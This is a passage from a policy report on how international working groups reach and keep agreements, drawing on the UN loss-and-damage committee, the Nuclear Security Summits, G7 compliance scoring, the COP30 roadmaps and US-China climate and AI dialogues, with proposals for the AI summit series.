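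The engineers could spend the first weeks of work on the Paris Call's publication format explaining which details of a test would reveal trade secrets. The nine government members would then decide what to leave out.

### How one government blocks a text

Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participant formally objects, so any one government can block it without giving a reason. Russia's delegation did this repeatedly in the November talks on autonomous weapons, until the wording it disliked was removed.

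Consensus quickly becomes harder to reach as a group grows. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of finding a given text intolerable, whatever the others think of it. A group of 16 would adopt the text 72% of the time, a group of 24 would adopt it 62% of the time, and all 193 UN members would adopt it only 2% of the time. In practice, governments follow their allies and drafters can anticipate many objections, so large conferences do adopt texts, but often by removing whatever somebody might object to.

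Voting would end the deadlock, but the losers can refuse to take part in the result. Developing countries had 14 of the 24 seats on the Transitional Committee and could have outvoted the rich countries on every point, but the rich countries might well have then refused to pay into the fund it was designing. Voting is safer when the majority can carry out the decision by itself, or when the losers give up little by accepting it, as when nine governments vote on the layout of a form.

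Groups that keep the consensus rule have three usual ways around a blockage.

#### A text from the chair

The Transitional Committee's co-chairs had planned for its fourth meeting, in October 2023, to be the last. UNFCCC's *Scenario note by the Co-Chairs of the Transitional Committee* (2023) explains that the members could not agree, so they added a fifth meeting in Abu Dhabi on 3 and 4 November. COP28 was due to open on 30 November.

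Rich countries wanted the World Bank to host the fund, whereas developing countries wanted a separate institution. In Climate Action Network's *Reactions to Loss and Damage Fund TC5 Meeting*, Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the bank's "donor-driven lending model" and "undemocratic governance structure". Critics feared that the countries most responsible for the damage would control the money for repairing it.

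On the first morning in Abu Dhabi, Bhutan's member said that developing countries would accept the bank for an interim period, with clear conditions and a way out. *Loss and Damage Fund* (Bomzan, 2023) reports that the committee settled on four years. The fund would have its own board and an independent secretariat, and the bank would have to meet a list of conditions.

The members still had to decide who should pay. Closed-door talks had produced nothing by 9:30 p.m. on the first day, so the co-chairs wrote a version themselves. At around 8 p.m. on the second day, they presented the whole package for members to accept or reject without changes. If the members rejected it, COP28 would probably receive only a report on procedure, without the design they had spent a year on.

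The text urged developed countries to continue their support and encouraged others to give "on a voluntary basis". The American member, Christina Chan, asked for a footnote marking the whole paragraph as voluntary. Members from seven developing countries replied that they also had long lists of complaints but would accept the text as it stood. They would have wanted changes too if the United States had got its footnote.

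Bomzan (2023), in *Loss and Damage Fund outcome adopted by Transitional Committee*, describes what followed. Chan asked what the process was for saying that the United States could not agree. The Finnish co-chair, Outi Honkatukia, replied that the text did not oblige anyone to pay anyway, but she would not reopen it. She asked several times whether the United States was objecting, got no clear answer, announced that she heard no objection and brought down the gavel. Reports conflict on whether Chan was in the room then. When Chan protested, the South African co-chair, Richard Sherman, described the committee's practice as "we do not veto consensus". A member with objections was expected to abstain.

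Bomzan writes for Third World Network, which sided with the developing countries, but the official summary agrees on the main events. The summary also records that the United States later withdrew its protest in writing. COP28 approved the package on its opening day.

Sherman's description of consensus would surprise many diplomats, who see the power to block a decision as the purpose of consensus. The co-chairs still managed to apply it, for several reasons. They came from opposite sides of the dispute, so neither side could easily dismiss the text as the other's. Nearly everyone preferred the package to nothing, and governments would have another chance to object at COP28. Chan also stopped short of saying "object", perhaps because the United States did not want to be the country that blocked a fund for flood victims.

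A chair could not have done the same to Russia in Geneva, where the delegation was willing to object openly. The method also causes some resentment. Arasu (2023), in *Mixed response to climate loss and damages talks set stage for conflict*, reported disappointment from the United States and several developing countries. If a chair used the method every year, governments would soon start objecting early and loudly as a precaution.

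#### Disagreement on the record

The internet group agreed to recommend a forum but could not agree on who should oversee the internet's address system. Its members put four models in the report. In the first, a council of governments linked to the UN would take over the American role. The second had no oversight body, though governments might get a stronger advisory role at ICANN. The third had a council of governments with a narrower remit, and the fourth divided the work among three new or reformed bodies. A separate background report noted whether the whole group or only some members held each opinion.

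An account published by Tudor Rose attributes the group's unanimous report partly to its being "not a negotiating group". The members wanted to understand each other and set out options, so no one's position had to prevail. Setting out options suits advisers, and the ozone panel does it too, but it doesn't work for a treaty, which cannot contain a different obligation for each of four schools of thought.

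Giving a summit a list of options narrows the argument, even if it can look like failure. Delegates at Tunis could compare four written proposals, whereas the first summit had only noted "differing views". A single government also has less to gain by blocking agreement, because the group can simply add its objection to the report.

#### A coalition of the willing

Supporters can also go ahead without an objecting government. France published the Paris summit statement without American or British support, and Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* still welcomed it as a positive signal, partly because China had signed.

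A working group can proceed without some countries if its text is useful without them. A common format for test results would help nine governments even if no others adopted it. A shared limit on what AI models may do would have little effect without the countries where companies build the most capable models, and might push some development into those countries.

### Host-country staff against a standing secretariat

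Staff from the host government have money, access to ministers and a strong reason to make the summit a success, but they go back to other work when the summit is over. The staff of a standing secretariat keep the records and remember who promised what, but the secretariat needs funding every year and an agreed location.

Four people ran the internet group's small temporary office, with help from three part-timers, an intern and three fellows. The International Telecommunication Union and the University of Strathclyde each lent one of the part-timers. Some of the group's knowledge was retained after it closed because its coordinator, Markus Kummer, went on to run the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum. The intern, Chengetai Masango, later headed the same secretariat.

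A secretariat's host can cause as much trouble as its cost. The OECD has extensive experience with AI policy, but *The Future of the AI Summit Series* points out that China is not a member, which could make an OECD secretariat harder to trust. The World Bank compromise suggests that governments can accept an imperfect host for a fixed period, with written conditions and an exit plan agreed in advance.

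Some of the benefits would cost very little. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a January 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes a central platform for recording discussions, decisions and action points, since the summits have no central host institution. It also raises the idea of permanent staff. Even two or three people with a complete file of past promises would be better than starting again in each new capital.

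### The Oxford proposals for the AI summits

In January 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* combined these choices into a plan. Researchers at the University of Oxford led the work, with 30 authors in all, including the British official who had organised the Bletchley summit. They proposed:

- **Two tracks.** A core group would negotiate on the most capable AI systems in Track 1. A wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public in Track 2.
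- **A hybrid secretariat.** A small team would stay in place from one summit to the next. Each host would add its own staff and keep a good deal of control.
- **Coordinated agendas.** The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika". A committee of Track 1 countries would keep a multi-year roadmap and set the Track 1 agenda, while the host set the agenda for Track 2.
- **Technical meetings between summits.** The core group would meet to review scientific developments, check progress on earlier commitments and prepare for the next summit.

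Possible members of Track 1 were Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would join them as members or observers. The memo argues for including companies because they hold the technical knowledge and would have to carry out much of what the governments agreed. Two of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would get a seat, and the memo lists their employer.

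The July 2026 update of *The Future of the AI Summit Series* repeats all four proposals. It argues that the series now needs "institutional maturity" so that larger public events do not crowd out the work on frontier AI (the most capable systems).

Governments have moved a little in this direction. The memo recommended that they name the next three hosts within six months, and hosts are now known up to 2028. Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva summit in 2027. India likewise co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own. This links each host to the next, but a troika would also include the previous host, the government most likely to remember what everyone promised.

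#### The case for staying informal

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* argues for changing the summits' informal arrangement but acknowledges its advantages. Governments joined the early summits partly because they did not have to join an organisation. Hosts could choose subjects that mattered to them, which brought in presidents and prime ministers, and negotiators could use that attention to get promises from companies. A formal body would need rules on membership and funding, and governments might spend a year or two negotiating those while AI systems kept improving.

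This is a good argument against a treaty organisation, but a weaker one against a team of five people who keep records, because they would do little to stop a president from choosing a summit's theme. The main group behind the memo also helped to run one of the early summits, so it had reason to judge them favourably. Both of the summits that the memo describes as successful took place before the United States changed its position.

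#### Keeping frontier talks small

A smaller group could discuss sensitive details that a large summit cannot. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, delegates from over 100 countries came to New Delhi, along with more than 20 heads of state and the leaders of the main AI companies. Nobody will explain to that audience how a model helped a tester design a pathogen. Testers need to share such details with each other, and only a few governments have people who can use them.

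The objection to a core group is that governments outside it will live with the results. A speaker in a United Nations transcript cites a preliminary scientific assessment that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are "not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions on AI governance. The speaker adds that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks get measured and in which languages. If nobody in the core group speaks Swahili, the tests may miss a model's dangerous answers in that language.

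The memo's list has this problem because it contains no country from Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all at Bletchley Park. The memo also proposes that the role of host rotate between regions, with Track 1 countries in each region bidding for it. With this list, no country in Africa or Latin America could bid. Switzerland, the host of the next summit, is also missing and would not have qualified. The memo presents the list as a possibility and proposes reviewing the criteria from time to time, but criteria such as national AI capabilities and control over leading companies will always favour the same few countries.

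A core group could hold open consultations alongside its closed meetings, as the internet group did. The Swiss hosts have made a start on this. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop in May, co-hosted by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, with participants from five regions. But consultation gives outsiders no say in the decision. They would have more influence under the Transitional Committee's method, with African governments choosing one member to speak for their region and Latin American governments choosing another. Kenya would be an obvious candidate because it already belongs to the network of AI institutes.

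Going from 16 members to 18 would make consensus slightly harder, lowering its chance from 72% to 70% under the invented odds used above.

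## Milestones, roadmaps and public reporting between meetings

A working group can have a clear mandate, a good chair and enough staff and still do very little for months. Its members have other jobs, and groups tend to stick with their first approach until about halfway to the deadline. To keep the work moving, organisers can set dates for interim products, have each government name an official responsible for its share of the work, schedule another summit where leaders must report, and publish who has done what.

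The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 combined all four. Because the summits then stopped, they also give some idea of how much of the work officials can continue without their leaders.

### Pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2010 President Obama invited other leaders to Washington to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting material for a nuclear bomb. Such a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and many countries without nuclear weapons kept some of this uranium for research reactors. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

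At the first summit the leaders backed a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. They also adopted a work plan of voluntary steps, such as joining treaties, tightening national rules and converting reactors to safer fuel. The leaders had not defined "vulnerable" or "secure", so when the deadline came in 2014, nobody could show whether they had reached the goal.

The national pledges were easier to check. In 2010, 29 countries made more than 50 of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit. Canada, Chile and Ukraine were among those that promised to give up highly enriched uranium, and an inspector can establish whether a building still contains it. Mexico promised to convert a research reactor to low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb.

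Diplomats called the national pledges made at the Nuclear Security Summits "house gifts", after the presents guests bring their hosts. A president who arrived without one would have stood out. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* records that all 53 participating states had made at least one by the end of the series.

From 2012, smaller groups of states also offered joint pledges, or "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling and training. In Seoul, 48 of the 53 countries joined at least one. The Arms Control Association and Partnership for Global Security (2015) consider them among the summits' most important innovations. Gift baskets avoid the problem with consensus because a government that dislikes a subject can stay out of that basket instead of blocking it.

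The baskets varied widely in what they committed states to do. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*, 27 states promised in 2016 to adopt national measures against insiders who might steal material or sabotage a plant. Another 29 signed a basket on the cybersecurity of nuclear facilities, agreeing to take part in two international workshops.

Each leader had a "sherpa", a senior official who prepared for the summit on the leader's behalf. Between summits, the sherpas and their deputies met several times to negotiate the communiqué and review the pledges. A sherpa whose government had done nothing had to face the others months before the summit, while there was still time to contact the responsible ministry. At the summit itself, states reported their progress since the last one, and the organisers of the 2016 meeting published the progress reports on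 its website.

Ukraine had promised to remove its highly enriched uranium by the Seoul summit in March 2012, and the last of it left the country that month. The summit very likely influenced the timing.

### How much did governments deliver?

A year after the first summit, in Washington, two non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, judged that governments had completed roughly 60% of the national commitments they made there. By March 2016 the White House (2016) counted more than 260 national commitments from the first three summits and considered over three quarters of them implemented. Obama told the last summit that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for more than 150 bombs.

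The Arms Control Association and Fissile Materials Working Group (2018) later reviewed the whole series and counted more than 935 actions by the 53 states, according to a press release from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This is consistent with the White House figure because an action is a smaller unit than a commitment. A government that had promised to protect its reactors better might take three actions: pass a law, train guards and ratify a treaty. Joint pledges are also hard to count. For the 2016 summit, the Arms Control Association lists 21 of these "gift baskets" and Brookings lists 13.

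The people counting were not neutral, since the White House was judging its own project and the non-profits wanted the pledging to continue. Some of the pledges were also easy to meet. Russia shut down a plutonium production reactor in the week of the first summit, but it had almost certainly decided to do so earlier. The 3.8 tons is also a small part of a world stock of close to 2,000 tons, most of it in military programmes that the summits largely did not address.

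The removals are still better evidence than most summit promises, because the uranium is either in a country or not, and about a dozen countries that used to have it no longer do. The summits probably affected when countries removed the material more than whether they intended to. For example, an official who already wanted to ship it away could tell the finance ministry that the president needed it gone by March.

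### After the last summit

In the Nuclear Security Summit's *2016 Communiqué* (2016), leaders ended the series "in this format" and affirmed that the 2010 work plan would continue to guide them. At the same meeting, governments made nearly 90 new national commitments but had no later summit scheduled at which they would have to report on them.

Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016), published nine days before the nuclear security summits ended, warned that the world could lose an effective tool if leaders stopped making regular commitments. It drew on *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016), a report that profiled each of the 53 countries so that outsiders could look up what each government had promised and done.

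To keep the process going, some participants set up a contact group in the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016). Each state would designate a senior official, and these officials would meet once a year to assess how well governments were carrying out their commitments. This kept the named officials and regular meetings, but officials now answered to other officials. Malin and Roth (2016), in *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, credit the summits with letting leaders "hold one another accountable". An annual meeting of civil servants could not do that.

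The public record is thinner from then on. The White House tally of implemented pledges excludes the 2016 commitments, and the non-profits' list of 935 actions stops at the end of the summits. It is therefore hardest to establish whether the 2016 pledges were carried out.

The Nuclear Security Summit's *2016 Gift Baskets* (2016) include a joint statement on consolidated reporting, with its own appendix, meant to let a government write one report on its nuclear security and use it for several international bodies. This could have helped, because reporting takes staff time and officials who must fill in four different forms on the same subject are likely to fill them all in badly.

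The AI summits, by contrast, have hosts up to 2028, so leaders will keep meeting, but governments have neither named officials to answer for earlier promises nor agreed to publish progress reports. Appointing those officials and publishing reports would cost less than holding a summit.

### How researchers score G7 and G20 promises

G7 and G20 promises provide many more cases than the nuclear summits. University of Toronto researchers have published annual reports on G7 compliance since 1996 and interim reports since 2002, according to the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020). The interim report appears when one host hands over to the next, roughly when a government could still change course before the next summit. The current edition of the manual, which gives coders their instructions, is from 2026.

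For each chosen commitment, a member gets +1 for keeping it, 0 for partial or unfinished work and −1 for failing to act. The researchers average the scores and convert the result to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

These percentages can be higher than the share of promises kept, because work in progress earns half credit. A government that had started work on every promise but completed none would score 50%. Governments would reach the G20's average compliance of 71% if they kept 42% of their promises and were still working on the other 58%.

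The first study of this kind covered 209 economic and energy commitments that G7 leaders made from 1975 to 1989. Kirton and Cormier (2015) review the study and report an average score of +0.307, or 66%, which they call weakly positive. The United Kingdom and Canada scored highest.

Recent G7 scores are higher but have fallen. Pirzada reports an interim average of 75% for 20 commitments from the Kananaskis summit, assessed between June and December 2025. Six of the 20 concerned the digital economy. The comparable average was 88% for the 2024 summit and 90% for the 2023 Hiroshima summit. With only 20 commitments in the sample, a small change in the number of difficult ones could explain much of the decline.

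#### Timetables

The G20 studies described earlier differ on whether deadlines go with higher or lower compliance. A paper on G20 climate performance by the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network, identifies a multi-year timetable as a "strong inhibitor" of compliance.

Scoring may be part of the explanation. Assessors look at the period between two summits, which is long enough for a government to finish something it promised for next year and get full marks. If the promise is for 2035, the government can at best show progress. Politics adds to the effect, because a minister who signs a ten-year goal will usually have left office before anyone can say it failed.

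If so, a distant goal is most useful when it is divided into parts due before each summit. The studies do not test this directly, and governments may agree to one-year deadlines mostly for work they have nearly finished.

#### Responsible institutions

Naming an institution is more consistently associated with compliance. Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021) found that G7 compliance with climate commitments averaged 73% and was higher when leaders referred to the subject's core international organisation, the UN climate convention. The Global Solutions Initiative reports the same association for the G20.

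However, mentioning an organisation is weaker than assigning it a task, because leaders who "support the work of" an organisation have not asked it to deliver anything. The organisation may help simply because it already has staff, data and a yearly meeting, and because officials in each capital deal with it regularly. That would still favour attaching an AI promise to a body such as the network of AI safety institutes, but the studies cannot show that naming the body in a communiqué is enough.

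Kirton and Rapson found higher compliance when G20 leaders used highly binding language, but here too governments probably choose strong verbs for things they already plan to do.

The Global Solutions Initiative adds that summits with more commitments have higher compliance. The six best summits had average compliance of 84% and 42 commitments, and the five worst had 56% and 33. If the commitment counts are totals for each group, the best summits averaged 7 commitments each and the worst 6.6, which is almost no difference. The finding is therefore not a good reason for hosts to add commitments.

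#### Easy promises

A more basic weakness of the scores is that a promise to attend two workshops counts as much as a promise to give up all of a country's highly enriched uranium. Suppose one government promises ten workshops and holds nine, while another promises to convert ten reactors, finishes four, starts four and neglects two. The first scores 90% and the second 60%, but most people would prefer the second government's results.

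Leaders could therefore get a better score by promising less. The researchers know about this problem, and the G7 Research Group's *Analytical and Compliance Studies* lists a March 2026 paper by Kirton on how to assess the ambition of a commitment. Until such a measure is in general use, a rising average may mean either that governments are doing more or that they are promising less. The wording of individual promises is more informative than the average.

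### Three climate roadmaps

A roadmap can appear quickly because it needs no negotiating group. Three recent examples, one each on finance, fossil fuels and forests, come from the presidency of COP30, the climate conference that Brazil hosted in Belém in November 2025. Governments had to decide what to do with them at the next conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey.

#### Finance: from Baku to Belém

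At COP29 in Baku in 2024, governments called for $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. They asked the presidencies of COP29 and COP30 to write a roadmap to that figure by a set date. The presidencies published it in November 2025, days before COP30 opened.

The Baku-Belém Roadmap avoids obliging anyone to act. SDG News notes that most of its proposed actions are worded with phrases such as "could consider" and "could adopt", and that it doesn't set an amount for any group of contributors to pay. In *Baku-Belém Roadmap Proposes Global Action Plan to Unlock Climate Finance* (2025), the Brazilian policy group Política por Inteiro found only one explicit promise of follow-up, that the Brazilian and Azerbaijani presidencies would convene experts and hold dialogues in 2026. It pointed out that neither country could guarantee that others would act.

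COP30 only "noted" the roadmap. According to Política por Inteiro's *Next steps for the Baku to Belém Roadmap to 1.3T* (2026), governments had too little time to consider it and disliked some of its content. The Brazilian hosts followed the reference to the roadmap with a firmer sentence, in which the parties decided to take action towards the $1.3 trillion. Supporters could cite that sentence later without any government having to endorse the roadmap.

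During 2026, Brazil treated the Baku to Belém roadmap as a work programme. The COP30 Presidency's *Baku to Belém to 1.3T Roadmap* promises support for a global system to monitor climate finance, and a first update on implementation at COP31. The Presidency's *COP30 unveils priorities to advance the Baku to Belém Roadmap to 1.3T* ties the work to other meetings, including those of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. These meetings served as milestones because finance ministers already attend them.

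The main product came out on 8 November 2026, the day before COP31 opened. In it, the presidency estimates that a set of measures could deliver $1.27 to $1.41 trillion a year by 2035, according to World Resources Institute's *Reaching $1.3 Trillion Climate Finance Relies on Swift, Sweeping Actions* (2026). The Rio Times' *Brazil Maps US$1.3 Trillion Climate Path* (2026) reports that current policies would bring in only $461 billion, leaving a gap of about $840 billion a year.

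Governments have a much better idea of what the goal would take than they had in Baku, but they have not agreed on what counts towards it. The higher path needs private money, and China argues that purely commercial investment should not count. A roadmap could give a total without resolving this objection, whereas a negotiating group would have had to resolve it or fail. At COP31, many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

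#### Fossil fuels and forests

The other two roadmaps had no mandate. At COP28 in 2023, governments agreed on "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" and on halting and reversing deforestation by 2030. Before COP30, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for roadmaps to both goals.

By the end of the conference, 93 countries supported the deforestation roadmap, according to Carbon Brief's *What is the Brazil-led ‘deforestation roadmap’?* (2026), but a decision required consensus among all parties. The conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, announced in the closing session that he would produce both roadmaps himself.

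He kept that promise. On 3 November 2026, six days before his successors took over, the COP30 Presidency launched the two documents as "voluntary, non-prescriptive contributions" that were not open to negotiation. He issued them on his own responsibility after the 196 parties could not agree to do so.

Both documents draw on consultations. The COP30 Presidency's *Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels Roadmap* reports that a call for views on fossil fuels brought 267 contributions, 21 of them from countries or groups of countries representing 115 parties. On forests, 18 countries and four negotiating blocs responded, along with scores of non-profits, research centres and other groups. At most 18 of the 93 supporters therefore responded individually, though the blocs may have represented others.

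The fossil fuel document gives governments a way to judge how ready they are for the transition by looking at their energy demand, energy supply and wider economy. A country that depends on oil exports would therefore find different first steps from one that imports coal. There is also a joint agenda of actions through 2033, and World Resources Institute's *Brazil Unveils Fossil Fuel Transition Roadmap as COP30 Presidency Legacy* (2026) mentions a Belém Readiness Index. Dunne (2026), in *What is in the global ‘roadmap’ for transitioning away from fossil fuels?*, calls the document the first of its kind.

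The forest roadmap contains no new commitments. Governments had already promised to end or reverse forest loss by 2030 in a 2014 declaration by 39 countries, a 2021 declaration by more than 140, and the COP28 decision. With four years left, they needed to know who would do what by when. Because the roadmap is voluntary, it can suggest tasks and deadlines but can't require governments to accept them.

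#### What happened in Antalya

Corrêa do Lago presented the fossil fuel roadmap at COP31 on 10 November. Dunne (2026), in *Fossil-fuel roadmap presented at COP31*, quotes him calling it "not a mandate" and "not related to the negotiations". The Brazilian presidency had already ended, and António Guterres, weeks from the end of his term as UN Secretary-General, asked current and future presidencies to continue the work.

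Supporters then tried to give the roadmap more permanent standing by getting it into the conference's main political text, the "Antalya pact". Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, describe the dispute, citing unnamed sources. The EU, along with some small island states and poorer countries, reportedly told the hosts they would reject a text without the roadmap. Negotiators from other developing countries replied that they could not join a consensus on a text that included voluntary initiatives.

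The EU claimed the support of 130 countries, but Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the request. The two figures cannot both be right, since there are fewer than 200 parties. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for the collapse. Carbon Brief confirms that the EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the pact, but describes a text with no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late, without a pact.

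Countries did use the roadmap outside the formal talks. During the conference, Denmark, Spain, Portugal, Luxembourg, Vanuatu and Tuvalu committed to roadmaps of their own, according to Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026). National roadmaps matter more than the global one in one respect, because national governments can pass laws and close power stations. But they also depend on who is in office. PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reports that Colombia has withdrawn from the coalition behind such plans, which it helped found.

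All three roadmaps exist because a presidency was willing to write them, so later presidencies don't have to use them. The finance roadmap is somewhat better protected because the parties asked for it and then decided to act towards its goal. The other two depend on countries choosing to adopt them. An AI summit host that publishes a roadmap in its last weeks should expect later hosts to be free to ignore it, unless the next host has agreed beforehand to put it on the agenda.

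### A reporting template

Governments could report on AI promises in a five-column table. The first row below is a nuclear pledge a government kept. The second is a promise from the Paris Call as the signatories left it, and the third is the same promise under the mandate sketched earlier.

| Promise | Owner | Date | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all highly enriched uranium | Government of Ukraine | Seoul summit, March 2012 | Completed shipments out of the country | Done |
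| Publish non-sensitive AI test results in a standard format | Nobody named | None | None specified | Impossible to judge |
| The same, under the sketched mandate | One named official in each of the nine governments | Public answer at the Geneva summit, 21–22 June 2027 | The answer, then a first result published in the format | Not due |

The promise should appear in its original words, because a later paraphrase can make it easier to meet. The owner should be a specific office that people can contact, not "participating countries". If the deadline is more than a year away, the owner should add a smaller product due before the next summit. The evidence should be something that an outsider can open or inspect, so a minister's speech about progress does not count.

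The last column needs only five possible entries: not due, done, partly done, late and changed. "Changed" covers cases like the AI companies that published safety frameworks on time and later weakened them. Owners can propose a status, but someone else should confirm it, as an outside group did when it graded the companies' Seoul commitments. The table has no overall score because an average would again reward owners for promising many easy items, such as workshops.

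## Running a working group between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up their own dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They had already worked together on climate change, where one of their groups reported in less than three months and another took two years to start.

In a group of two, only two governments can veto a text. Under the hypothetical odds used earlier, they would adopt it 96% of the time, compared with 72% for a group of 16. But a two-country group has no neutral chair to write a compromise, so disputes that officials can't settle go to the two presidents.

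A large group can also keep working when two of its members fall out, but a two-country group can't. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of a quarrel, perhaps over an unrelated subject, that stops the talks. A three-month task would then have a 91% chance of finishing without interruption, but a one-year task only 69%.

### The climate group of 2013

The two governments set up a Climate Change Working Group in April 2013, when the American secretary of state, John Kerry, visited Beijing. Their chief climate negotiators, Todd Stern and Xie Zhenhua, led it. The group had until that July's Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a yearly meeting of senior ministers, to propose ways of cooperating.

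The group reported on time with five joint initiatives, on vehicles, electricity grids, carbon capture, greenhouse gas data and energy efficiency. None required either country to limit its emissions. At the next yearly dialogue, in July 2014, companies and research institutes from the two countries signed eight agreements on joint projects.

Four months later, Presidents Obama and Xi announced their joint climate targets. Stern and Xie took part in both the talks on the targets and the working group, which did not negotiate the targets itself. The group had given the two men a reason to keep meeting and some results to show their presidents. Both presidents also wanted a climate deal by then, so they might have reached one without the group.

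The group had no end date. It lapsed after Donald Trump first became president in 2017.

### The group promised at Glasgow

At the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, the United States and China promised to set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s. They said it would meet regularly but didn't specify what it would produce.

The group was still not running when China suspended climate talks on 5 August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Contacts resumed after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November. The governments did not announce until the Sunnylands Statement of November 2023 that the group would begin work on subjects such as methane and the energy transition.

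In 2024 the climate envoys met in Washington and Beijing, and the two countries held a summit on methane and similar gases with Azerbaijan at COP29. The most concrete result came from the Sunnylands Statement, in which both countries had promised that their 2035 targets would cover every greenhouse gas. The United States kept the promise in December 2024 and China did in September 2025. This was a real change for China, whose earlier target for peak emissions covered only carbon dioxide. But diplomats had settled the point before the working group started, so the group can't take much credit for it.

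The group's work stopped after Trump returned to office in January 2025 and began to withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement. It had been active for about 14 of the 38 months since Glasgow.

### A single meeting in Geneva

The first official talks on AI also came out of a meeting between presidents. Biden and Xi agreed to hold them when they met in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department represented the United States, and the foreign ministry led China's delegation.

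The two sides issued no joint statement. According to their separate summaries, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides held no second round under Biden, but in Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without a working group, probably because neither was planning to let a machine make that decision.

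### From Manhattan to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments announced new channels for consultation. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which collects specialists' views, describes the promise of these channels as uncertain.

AI then came up in the trade talks. In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

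Xi visited Washington later that week. The day after the visit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the dialogue, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details".

One reason was a lack of time. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the two countries had left specific questions for November. The account's article, carried in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists some of them: which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

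The governments did not answer these questions in public before the leaders met again. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the September agreement had not listed model testing as a subject. A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert.

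The governments also use different names for the dialogue. China calls it an "AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders chose that term. The difference could matter if American officials decided that an incident involving an ordinary model was outside the agreement.

#### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue has taken place. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, would advance the dialogue. When the presidents met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. But the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026),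 mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Five days later, an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next round as set for November.

Officials may have held the round privately, treated the Shenzhen meeting as the round, or let the date pass. If they held it, they have not said publicly who led it or what it settled.

Bessent returned from Shenzhen with a different result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese account of the meeting records only Xi's general point that AI must stay under human control. Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement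 will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The presidents' next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with a tariff truce and unfinished tariff cuts.

### Should trade officials run the talks?

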